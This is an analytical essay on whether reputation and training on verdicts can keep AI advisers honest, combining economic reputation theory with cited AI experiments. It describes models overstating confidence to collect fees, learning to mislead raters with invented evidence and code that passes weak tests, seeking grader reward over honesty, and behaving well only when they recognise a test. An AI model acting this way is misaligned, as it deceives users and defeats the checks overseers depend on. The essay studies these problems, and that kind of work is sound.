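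Suppose one adviser expects a cheap coating to protect a steel bridge for decades, while another expects rust to weaken the bridge within five years. The user asks both to predict the thickness of the steel after 30 months, then after 15, and keeps trying earlier dates until he finds the first at which their predictions differ measurably, which is eight months. If the coating can go on a test panel first, measuring the panel at eight months will settle the disagreement long before the bridge is in danger. A deceptive adviser can't easily avoid the test by agreeing that there will be some rust at eight months, because it would then have to explain why the rust stops.

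The method works here because rust builds up gradually, engineers can measure it, and the user can wait eight months. The search finds the date when the predictions diverge but cannot bring it forward. If they diverge only in month 50, the user has to wait until then or decide without the answer. Someone also has to know what to measure, because a user can ask about the thickness of steel at month 30 but not about "everything", and a deceptive adviser won't volunteer the measurement that would expose it. The participant who proposed the search thought in 2025 that language models were terrible at finding cheap tests to tell two hypotheses apart. The TasteVal results suggest that this has changed, at least for experiments that give quick answers.

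In other cases, the advisers' predictions do not differ any earlier. For example, one adviser might predict that an AI system running a power grid will always behave well, while another predicts that it will behave well until its control is secure and then abuse that control. Both expect the same records for every month before the abuse, so unless someone can inspect the system's intentions directly, no one can tell which adviser is right before the disaster. A deceptive adviser can create the same situation deliberately by copying the predictions an honest adviser would make for the checkable period and lying only about what comes later.

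Sometimes two advisers' predictions differ too little to help show which adviser is right. Suppose one gives an early warning sign a 30% chance of appearing and the other gives it 25%. Seeing the sign shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 1.2, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take checking about 470 independent signs of this kind. Disputes about rare disasters often involve similarly small differences and few signs to observe.

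The user's own choice can also prevent a check. If an adviser warns against a plan and the user drops it, nobody finds out whether the plan would have failed. The lag is then infinite, so a deceptive adviser can steer users away from good options with little risk of being caught.

An adviser can also partly control the lag by choosing when to commit to a prediction. Smirnov and Starkov (2026) model an analyst who knows how competent he is, cares about his reputation and chooses when to predict a future event. They find equilibria in which earlier reports are more credible and more informative. Yet making any report hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, while staying silent gradually improves it. The model concerns competence, not honesty, but it suggests that users who want early, testable predictions will have to demand them.

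The closest thing to a test of the interval search is a project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. For eight weeks in 2023, 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their views. By the end, the concerned group's median forecast was still 20%, while the median among the sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records at prediction, was 0.12%.

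One of the best questions they found was whether the independent evaluator METR or a similar group would report that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' forecasts, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The questions that mattered most to one side were also mostly different from those that mattered to the other.

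These participants were trying to find where their predictions differed, which a deceptive adviser would not do. But the institute had chosen people with a stubborn disagreement, and it notes that they would probably disagree less already if one question could settle the dispute. Better ways of finding questions may also help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees* used structured interviews with experts to produce questions for 2030 that were on average nine times more informative than popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

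If no early question separates two advisers, the user might still trust the one with the better record on other short-range questions. A 2022 forecasting tournament allows a partial test. Its 169 specialists and superforecasters made short-range predictions and estimated the long-run risks to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Accuracy on these was almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about the long-run risks, so it gave little guidance on which long-run view to trust.

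The forecasters may have been too similar in skill for a correlation to show. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and individuals did no better than a rule that predicts no change. The choice of questions also matters. On four measures of AI progress, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, while superforecasters had given it only 9.7%. A user who wants long-range advice about AI might reasonably give those four questions more weight than the ones about hydrogen prices, but four questions are a small sample. Scoring long-range forecasts against those of other forecasters would avoid the wait, but it would measure agreement rather than accuracy.

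## When a reputation makes a self-interested adviser honest

An adviser that cares enough about the future may stay honest, but there is another possible equilibrium in which users expect lies and ignore all advice. Economists have found that this second equilibrium can break down if users see even a small chance that the adviser is honest by nature, because a self-interested adviser then has a reason to behave like an honest one.

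### Why imitating honesty pays

Kreps and Wilson (1982) used such a doubt in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* to explain how a chain store could gain a reputation for being tough on new competitors. Without that doubt, the store has no reason to fight the last competitor, so it has none to fight the one before, and so on back to the first. An adviser with a known retirement date can lose the reason to be honest in a similar way, and a similar doubt can prevent this.

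In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain the mechanism with a firm and its customers, but their payoffs also suit an adviser and its users. Each month a new user decides whether to rely on the adviser. Honest work takes effort, so the adviser earns more by lying. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the user relies on it, and 1 instead of 0 if the user ignores it. The user relies on it only if honest advice is more likely than not. When everyone knows that the adviser is self-interested, there is an equilibrium in which it always lies, users always ignore it, and it earns 1 a month.

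Now suppose users think there is a 1% chance that the adviser is honest by nature and never lies. A self-interested adviser can exploit this by being honest every month. Any user who ignores its advice must think the advice is at most 50% likely to be honest. When the advice turns out to be honest, the probability that the adviser is honest by nature at least doubles. Six such surprises raise it from 1% to at least 64%, so users can ignore the adviser for at most six months. With a monthly discount factor of d, its average income is then at least 2 × d^6. That is 1.88 at d = 0.99, so an adviser this patient would never settle for 1 a month. At d = 0.8 the guarantee is only 0.52, which is too low to rule out an income of 1 a month.

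Even if users think only one adviser in a million is honest by nature, the limit rises only from six months to 19. Noisy checks have a larger effect. If good results follow honest advice two-thirds of the time and dishonest advice one-third of the time, users who again start out thinking that 1% of advisers are honest by nature might ignore an honest adviser for an average of up to 81 months.

The mechanism also needs users to learn how the advice turned out even if they ignored it. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, customers learn about a firm only by buying from it. If customers start out distrustful, they never buy and so never learn about the firm, which may never earn anything even though they think it might be honest.

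### Building credibility and spending it

A self-interested adviser imitates honesty only while doing so benefits it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Someone who serves reliably becomes credible, and in some situations can then gain by betraying that trust.

For example, a client who pays 10 a month is worth 190 in future income to an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95. If the client always discovers a lie within the month, the adviser will give honest advice about phone contracts and home insurance, where a lie might bring in 20 or 30, but it will lie when a pension fund offers a commission of 250. By then the adviser has a record of honest advice, so the client is more inclined to trust it than at the start.

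A truthful record on small matters is also weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because an adviser that would lie only about large matters builds up the same record as an honest one.

Sellers with longer good records can even provide worse service. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) studies a seller who can easily erase bad entries from its record. As its good record grows, the seller's reputation improves, but it becomes less likely to supply high quality and more tempted to erase a bad entry, because each further good entry adds less to its reputation and a bad one would damage it more. Mailath and Samuelson describe a related model by Eduardo Faingold and Yuliy Sannikov in which firms with middling reputations work hardest, because those at the top can relax and those at the bottom give up.

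It can be rational for an agent with a bad reputation to make no effort to repair it. Levine (2021), in *The Reputation Trap*, points out that few people want to deal with such an agent, so its good behaviour may go unnoticed. The same agent might work hard to keep a good reputation if it had one.

Because honest advisers sometimes make mistakes, a deceptive one can profit from false answers repeatedly. If honest advisers never made mistakes, a single false answer would expose it. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to insiders with noisy private information about an asset. When an insider's announcement turns out to be wrong, the public cannot tell whether it was a lie or an honest error.

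Suppose an honest tipster is right 80% of the time, while a deceptive one with the same information reverses one tip in five and is right 68% of the time. Each wrong tip multiplies the odds that the tipster is honest by 0.63 and each right one by 1.18, so three right tips offset a wrong one. The deceptive tipster's odds take about 75 tips on average to fall by a factor of 20.

Benabou and Laroque conclude that markets may need rules that restrict insiders' trading where truthfulness is hard to verify. Such rules do not depend on better checks because they reduce the gain from lying. A ban on commissions would likewise reduce an AI adviser's gain from lying.

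### Why reputations fade

Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that, under fairly general conditions, even a patient self-interested adviser cannot keep imitating an honest one forever if users see only noisy evidence of its behaviour. In the long run, users become almost certain that it is self-interested. The theorem assumes that enough evidence would eventually reveal how the adviser behaves, and that a trusted adviser would gain in the short run by lying.

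The proof works by contradiction. Suppose users never found out which kind of adviser they had. The self-interested adviser would then have to behave almost exactly like an honest one, since users would otherwise notice the difference over time. Users would come to expect honest advice from either kind, so a failed check would hardly reduce their trust. But then the adviser would lose almost nothing by lying, so it would start to lie.

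The theorem does not specify how long this takes. A patient adviser may gain most of the benefits of its reputation first, and users may get years of honest advice. Still, the result counts against the hope that accumulating records will make advisers permanently honest.

Renewed doubt about a firm's competence can prevent the decline. In a model that Mailath and Samuelson published in 2001, inept firms occasionally replace competent ones without customers noticing. Customers therefore never become certain that a firm is competent, so a competent firm always has a reason to demonstrate that it is. Replacing AI models frequently makes late verdicts less informative, but it could have a similar benefit by keeping users' beliefs open to change, provided that the company cares how they judge the next version.

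Users can also benefit from knowing less about the past. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022), they do not know the exact order of a patient player's earlier actions, so they cannot tailor their response to each lapse. As a result, the punishments that sustain cooperation also hurt that player in other situations, which can deter it from exploiting its reputation.

### When well-meaning advisers hide the truth

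An adviser that wants the best for the user may still lie to protect its reputation. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who thinks affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She fears that if she says so, policymakers will think she is racist and discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken, even if she cares only about getting good policies adopted.

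The same logic applies to an investor who asks whether to buy a share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-meaning adviser has information that is right 90% of the time, while a biased adviser always says "buy". The investor initially thinks the two types equally likely and later sees whether the share rose. If the well-meaning adviser always reports its information, an adviser that recommends against buying proves that it is not biased. Recommending the purchase damages an adviser's reputation even if the share rises, because the investor's belief that it means well drops from 50% to 47%. If the share falls, that belief drops to 9%.

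The well-meaning adviser cares about reputation because it determines how much influence the adviser will have later. Suppose a share is as likely to rise as to fall. In the last round of Morris's model, when nobody has a reputation left to protect, a recommendation to buy raises the investor's estimate of the chance of a rise to 63% if the adviser's reputation is 50%, and to 83% if it is 90%. The adviser may therefore advise against buying a good share now to gain influence later. Once investors realise this, they also learn less from advice against buying. If the adviser cares enough about the future, investors learn nothing from the advice.

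Morris distinguishes three effects of letting users judge an adviser by its earlier advice. Biased advisers moderate their advice (discipline), users learn whom to trust (sorting), and well-meaning advisers may stop speaking sincerely. Any of these effects can outweigh the others, so users may be better or worse off when advisers care more about their reputations.

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, found a case in which reputation destroys the whole value of the relationship. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, explain it with the example of a car mechanic. Half the cars need a new engine and half need a tune-up. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one is worth −2. The mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer, so he wants to do the right repair. But customers think there is a 10% chance that he is a crook who replaces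 every engine, and they learn only which repair he did on earlier visits.

An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a crook replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 16 to 9 after four replacements in a row. Customers leave once the odds pass 2 to 1, so a fifth replacement would drive them away for good. If the next car does need a new engine, a patient, honest mechanic will do a tune-up instead. That costs him 2 today but proves that he is not a crook.

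Customers can work this out too. A mechanic who does a tune-up whatever the car needs is worth −0.5 to them on average, so they already stay away after four replacements. Since a fourth replacement would lose him his customers, the mechanic has a reason to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier replacement, back to the first, so nobody hires him. An AI adviser that users suspect of promoting its maker's products would be in a similar position whenever one of those products was the best choice.

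Ely and colleagues show that the problem persists if customers also get imperfect evidence about whether repairs worked. It disappears if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic is honest by nature. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses are avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives. A company that expects to use the same adviser for years may therefore fare better than a stream of one-time users, partly because it has reason to try an adviser it doubts to learn more about it.

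### What rivals change

In these models, users choose between one adviser and no adviser. Suppose a lie lowers a user's confidence in the adviser's honesty from 99% to 96%. If 96% is still high enough for the user to stay, the adviser loses nothing by lying. But if a rival charges the same and the user is still 99% confident in its honesty, the user can switch.

Johannes Hörner's 2002 model of competing firms builds on this threat. Disappointed customers leave for firms they trust more, so even a firm with an excellent reputation has to keep up its effort. This counters the complacency that makes reputations fade. But customers also leave after bad luck, which eventually drives good firms out of the market. If clients always left after one failed check, an honest adviser that failed 10% of checks would keep each client for only ten checks on average.

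Rivals can also help to bring out the truth. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed why this matters in a 2006 model of news firms. In the model, readers want accurate news but do not know which firms are good at finding it. When readers cannot check a story, they think better of a firm that agrees with them, because they believe they are probably right and that a good firm is more likely to be right. Firms therefore slant their reports towards what readers already believe.

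Suppose a user is 70% sure that a claim is true. The user thinks the adviser is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a competent adviser who is right 85% of the time, and expects both to report what they find. If the adviser says the claim is true, the probability the user gives to it being an expert rises from 50% to 52%. If it says the claim is false, that probability falls to 45%. A competent adviser whose evidence points against the claim should think the claim is 71% likely to be false, but the adviser will seem more likely to be an expert if it says the claim is true.

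The incentive changes if the truth may come out later. The belief that the adviser is the expert rises to 54% if its report proves right and falls to zero if the report proves wrong. With these numbers, the competent adviser does better by reporting its evidence if the truth comes out more than 23% of the time.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition between independently owned firms can reduce slant because each firm may reveal what another got wrong. If each rival had an independent 10% chance of exposing the truth, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19% with two rivals and 27% with three, so adding the third could make honesty worthwhile. Three copies of the same AI model would give much less protection because they would tend to miss the same things.

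### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies reputation theory to AI. In its model, an AI adviser says how confident it is that it can do a task, and the user decides whether to delegate it or do it alone. Delegating uses fewer resources but may fail.

In the tested version, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. The user can always complete it alone, but the effort takes away 0.50 of that value. The adviser charges 0.10 to attempt it, whether or not it succeeds. The adviser privately learns whether the task is easy or hard, then reports high or low confidence. It has an 85% chance of completing an easy task and a 15% chance of completing a hard one. Delegating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 60%, so a fully informed user would delegate only the easy tasks.

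The user doesn't know how honest or how able the adviser is. An honest adviser reports its true chance of success, while a self-interested one reports whatever will earn it the most fees. For an able adviser 80% of tasks are easy, compared with 20% for a less able one. The game lasts two rounds, and the user sees a task's outcome only after delegating it.

Honest reporting by everyone cannot be an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, they would take high confidence to mean that the task was easy. Easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so the user would attribute any failure to bad luck. A self-interested adviser could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust if the task failed.

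The user must therefore allow for bluffing, which means claiming high confidence on a hard task. In the second round, a self-interested adviser has no future fees to protect, so it always bluffs if the user will delegate after a high report. In the first round, whether it bluffs depends on how well its reputation would survive the bluff. The table covers users who delegate only after a high report and would trust such reports even if every self-interested adviser bluffed.

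| Reputation | After a delegated high report | The adviser bluffs on every hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The user's trust survives even a failure | Always |
| Fragile | Trust survives a success but not a failure | If the first fee has more than 46% of the weight |
| Exposed | Trust is lost whatever happens | If the first fee has more than 50% of the weight |

Suppose self-interested advisers bluff on every hard task. If the user starts 90% sure that the adviser is honest and 90% sure that it is able, a failure lowers the belief in its honesty to 75%. The user will still delegate after the next high report, so this reputation is robust. If both beliefs start at 50%, a failure lowers the belief in honesty to 13% and the user stops delegating, so this reputation is fragile.

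Arghal and colleagues call the 46% figure the myopia threshold. If an adviser with a fragile reputation bluffs on a hard task, it gains a fee now and has an 85% chance of losing the next one. It therefore gains by bluffing if it gives the first fee more than 0.85 times the weight it gives the second.

More patient advisers with fragile reputations still bluff on some hard tasks. If they never did, the user would again blame failures on bad luck, and bluffing would carry no penalty. Their equilibrium bluffing rate depends on the user's beliefs and ranges from 14% to 93% across the study's fragile cases. Making an adviser even more patient does not lower it. When a reputation is robust, a bluff puts no future fee at risk, so patience has no effect and the most trusted advisers are the least restrained.

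Advisers can also have a reason to understate their confidence, because a user who does the task alone learns nothing about how well the adviser would have done. In equilibrium, they do this only if the user thinks most advisers are self-interested. A self-interested adviser then claims low confidence on its easy tasks and high confidence on some of its hard ones, which partly reverses the meaning of its reports.

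### A language model in the adviser's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, play the first round as the adviser. They gave it the rules, the user's beliefs and its true chance of success, so any overclaiming could not be due to misjudging its own ability. In about 4,000 trials, it claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail.

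The prompt told the model it was a strategic adviser and should maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore measures how the model pursues fees once it has that goal, but not how often a model would adopt the goal unprompted. The bluffing rate also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% of hard tasks across the five formats with reported rates.

The theory predicts that the model will always bluff when its reputation is robust, but it did so only 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the weight of the first fee. Its estimates suggest that it misjudged the user. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. With a robust reputation, it was sure to get a second fee but expected less than half of it. When its estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. A model that predicted users' responses more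 accurately might therefore bluff more.

The researchers also gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions, this time without telling it how likely it was to be right. It answered each question once normally and once as part of the game. In the game, its average confidence rose from 82.2% to 85.8%, while its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 66.5%. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of that increase came from the fall in accuracy, which the researchers could not explain.

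The clearer sign of harm is that the model's confidence became less informative. In ordinary use, the model was on average 28.5 percentage points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. In the game, the difference was only 13.9 points. When it claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time in ordinary use and 74.0% in the game.

Arghal and colleagues also estimated how much the bluffing in the first experiment would harm users. A user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of what they could have gained by delegating to an honest adviser. If the user knew exactly how often the adviser bluffed, 71% of that loss would remain, and the user would recover only about a fifth of the potential gains. When an adviser reports high confidence on both easy and hard tasks, a suspicious user can discount all its reports but still cannot tell which tasks are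 easy.

These losses are calculations and involved no human users. They combine the model's measured behaviour in the first round with the assumption that every self-interested adviser bluffs whenever it can in the second round. About two-thirds of the loss comes from the second round, so the 68% figure depends heavily on that assumption.

Greater ability reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If every adviser were self-interested and the user believed all their reports, at least 64% of the advisers would have to be able. Otherwise, the user would be better off with no adviser. Even if all of them were able, the user would lose 36% of the potential gains.

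### Adding a second adviser

The Confidence Game has only one adviser, and the user's only alternative is to do the work themselves. A rival adviser could make bluffing riskier. In the robust example, the user kept delegating after a failure lowered their belief in the adviser's honesty from 90% to 75%. If a rival charged the same fee and the user's belief in its honesty and in its ability were both still 90%, the user would do better to switch. The first adviser's reputation would then no longer be robust, and a bluff could cost it the next fee.

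But a rival could also give an adviser more to lose by admitting doubt. If a lone adviser reports low confidence, the user does the task alone and may return next time, whereas a rival may take the task and keep the user. Low confidence also makes an adviser look less able. If the user believes the adviser's reports and is initially 50% sure that it is able, a report of high confidence raises that to 80% and a report of low confidence lowers it to 20%. An honest adviser that gets a hard task first could therefore lose the user to a rival that claims to find everything easy.

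The user could ask both advisers about the same task before choosing one. If success depends mostly on the task and only one adviser says it expects to fail, the other will find it harder to blame a later failure on bad luck. But if the user pays only the adviser that gets the task, neither earns anything by giving that warning.

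## What happens when verdicts are used to train the adviser

Training on verdicts can change a model's behaviour even if the model never calculates what it would gain. This training resembles sorting, except that the competitors are different ways of answering within a single model.

### How approved answers spread

In the simplest scheme, developers collect many answers, keep those that reviewers approve of, and train the model to produce more like them. Suppose one way of answering makes up a share x of all answers and wins approval at rate r, while the average answer wins it at rate r̄. After one round its share is x × r/r̄, so the change is

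Δx = x × (r − r̄) / r̄.

Answers that score above average spread, and the rest decline. This is a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how fitter types take over a population. Policy-gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, follow the same principle. They make an answer more likely if it scores above average and less likely if it scores below. In the simplest case, a small step of size η changes the share by η × x × (r − r̄). (Real training adjusts parameters that many behaviours share, so the speeds differ and one behaviour can pull others along.)

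In the earlier example of the mole, reviewers approved 60% of the time when the adviser hedged and 70% of the time when it simply said "harmless". Suppose the adviser initially gives the unhedged answer in 10% of cases. Average approval is 61%, so one round of training raises the share of unhedged answers to 11.5%. After 29 rounds it is 91%.

Suppose a dermatologist would judge the hedged answer sound 95% of the time and the unhedged one 80%. Over those 29 rounds, the share of sound answers falls from 93.5% to 81.4%, but approval rises from 61% to 69%, so developers who tracked only approval would think the adviser was steadily improving.

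The dermatologist's verdicts could reverse the trend. If they replaced the reviewers' verdicts on a random 40% of answers, the two ways of answering would score equally, and above 40% the hedged answer would spread. If the dermatologist could judge only 5% of answers, each of those verdicts would have to count about 13 times as much as a reviewer's to have the same effect. The dermatologist's verdicts would also have to arrive while the company was still training the model or its successor, so a verdict that takes five years would be little use.

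Training can spread only what the model already does at least occasionally, but even a very rare behaviour can become common. At the same approval rates, an unhedged answer that starts at one in a million would make up half of all answers after 90 rounds, provided it appears in the samples.

None of this depends on who gives the verdicts. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats training and customers' choices as one process, because a customer who gives the next job to whichever copy of a model completed the last one is also selecting by results. In practice, though, a dissatisfied customer takes away only their own business, while a verdict used in training can change the answers every customer gets.

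### Correct verdicts can spread a bad habit

The mole example went wrong because the reviewers were poor judges. But a model can also learn bad habits from verdicts that are always correct.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a more general rule for how traits spread. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by the covariance of ω and s. This is the main term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits change from one generation to the next. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the rule reduces to the replicator equation.

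A trait can spread without causing the high score, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker.

One experiment tested this with a very small language model and multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, for example that another person had suggested option D. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of hints that were right ranged from 10% to 90% across training runs. After 100 updates, models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test.

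The checks in this experiment were always correct, yet training on them taught the model to agree with people. A hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as guessing among four options, and it was presumably more accurate than this model's own arithmetic. A stronger model would have little use for hints about arithmetic. But users who seek advice often have an opinion already, and if that opinion is usually right, an adviser can earn good verdicts on hard questions by repeating it.

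### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers, voters and social media users. In each contest, two messages about the same product, candidate or news event competed for the approval of 20 simulated people. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all 20, each with a different persona.

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, much like the scheme that keeps approved answers. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. The researchers then used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to check messages about new products, candidates and events for deception and other harms.

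El and Zou report 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of contests against its untrained version. The increases in deception are relative, and the starting rates were low. The sales and election figures also combine results from different training runs. The model that gained 6.3 points in sales produced 5.7% more misrepresentation, not 14.0%. The table keeps each run's results together.

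| Task | Model and method | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
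| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model praised the soft silicone of a watch case whose product description didn't mention silicone. In the tenth combination, Llama's social media posts became less deceptive.

Real people also preferred the sales pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback, choosing them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2%) run by El and Zou.

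The simulated customers chose as soon as they had read the pitches. Nobody received a product, asked for a refund or warned other buyers, so only the appeal advantage counted. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when companies train advisers to compete for approval without later checks, but not what would happen if deceived customers could find out and leave.

It also doesn't show that deception won the contests. With text feedback, misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by only 0.32 percentage points. Even if each of those extra pitches won only because of the misrepresentation, they would explain just 0.32 points of a 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the limit is 3.1 of 7.5 points. Under rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its sales barely changed.

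Much of the deception may therefore have accompanied more persuasive writing without helping to persuade. If so, a seller could filter it out and keep most of the gain, at least for the kinds of deception that GPT-4o can detect. Some of the increase may also have come from fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's preferences. Training the same models on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two effects.

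### Training against the raters

El and Zou's audience could not check the claims, but raters who can check and want to be right may not do much better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings or on an automatic imitation of them. They asked people to judge the trained models' answers and paid them more for correct verdicts. The raters had three minutes for each question about a long passage and ten minutes for each program.

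After the models were trained, raters approved their answers on the passage task 6 to 9 percentage points more often and their programs 14 points more often, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In one version of the passage task, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards.

When users sort advisers with fixed characters, each adviser's chance of failing a check stays the same while evidence accumulates, but training on verdicts changed that chance. In the passage task, a wrong answer failed a rater's check 59% of the time before training and only 35% afterwards. Verdicts became less informative because developers had trained the model on similar verdicts.

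In the programming task, raters usually wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the raters' tests but were still partly wrong, and its code became harder to read. When answering questions about the passages, it learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. A detector that had been nearly perfect at finding deliberately planted flaws did no better than chance on these unplanned ones.

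These were small models by today's standards, and the raters had little time. Since then, developers have come to use far more reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks that a program can score. An invented quotation won't help a model pass a mathematical test, but the model can still learn to raise its score without doing the task as intended.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A grader is any process that scores a model's output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

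The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

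They applied this to versions saved at different stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

The late version was therefore very honest when it thought honesty would score well, and would probably have had an excellent record with a grader known to reward honesty. We could learn little from that record about how it would answer when it expected no reward for honesty. In this respect the model resembles a self-interested adviser under discipline more than one that is honest by nature, although the experiment doesn't show whether it wanted reward for its own sake.

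The trend also appeared in harmless coding style choices. Across 14 tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, such as users and developers, the models' responses changed comparatively little over the run.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks.

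The variety of the training may matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

For example, suppose training lasts 200 rounds. A trick that works in only one environment becomes 1.10 times as common with each round of training there, while the general habit of working out what the grader rewards becomes 1.05 times as common in every round. If there is only one environment, the trick grows faster. With 20 environments and 10 rounds in each, each trick becomes only 2.6 times as common, while the general habit becomes about 17,000 times as common. The habit would overtake the tricks even if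 it started out 6,000 times rarer. A toy model in *Physics of RL* also shows that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. It is still unknown whether this explains the difference between o3 and Olmo.

Honesty is a general habit too, so if graders reward it in varied training, it could spread to other situations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, a team at OpenAI added a small amount of training on realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and humility. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including ones for deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results outside health.

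This is some of the best evidence that verdicts can make an adviser more honest, but a reward-seeking model could also do well on honesty benchmarks. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, compares this kind of selection to Bayesian updating. If honesty and reward-seeking earn the same scores throughout training, the outcome depends on which was more likely at the start.

### When both kinds of adviser pass

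Economists call it pooling when parties with different motives behave alike, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their motives. A deceptive adviser that can tell when it is being checked can be honest during checks and lie the rest of the time. It will fail checks exactly as often as an honest adviser, so no number of checks will distinguish them.

Imperfect recognition of checks is nearly as bad as perfect recognition. In the earlier example with failure rates of 10% and 40%, a user needs about 13 checks to reach odds of 20 to 1 if the deceptive adviser never recognises a check. If it recognises 90% of checks and behaves honestly in those cases, the user needs about 700. If it recognises 99%, the user needs about 61,000.

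UK AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, one recent model tested before its release considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such suspicion can lead to pooling only if the model can tell tests from ordinary work. A model that suspected a test just as often in ordinary work would have the same reason to behave well there.

Researchers may struggle to tell whether a model thinks it is being tested. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, models sometimes reasoned about tests too elaborately for this to be clear. A model can also recognise a safety test but misjudge what the test rewards, for instance by concluding that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones.

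Training a model not to tell the lies that checks catch could make its record less informative. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may teach a model only what graders reward in particular settings, without changing its goals. The record would then improve while unchecked advice stayed the same. Even tests of reward-seeking have this problem. In one of their examples, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

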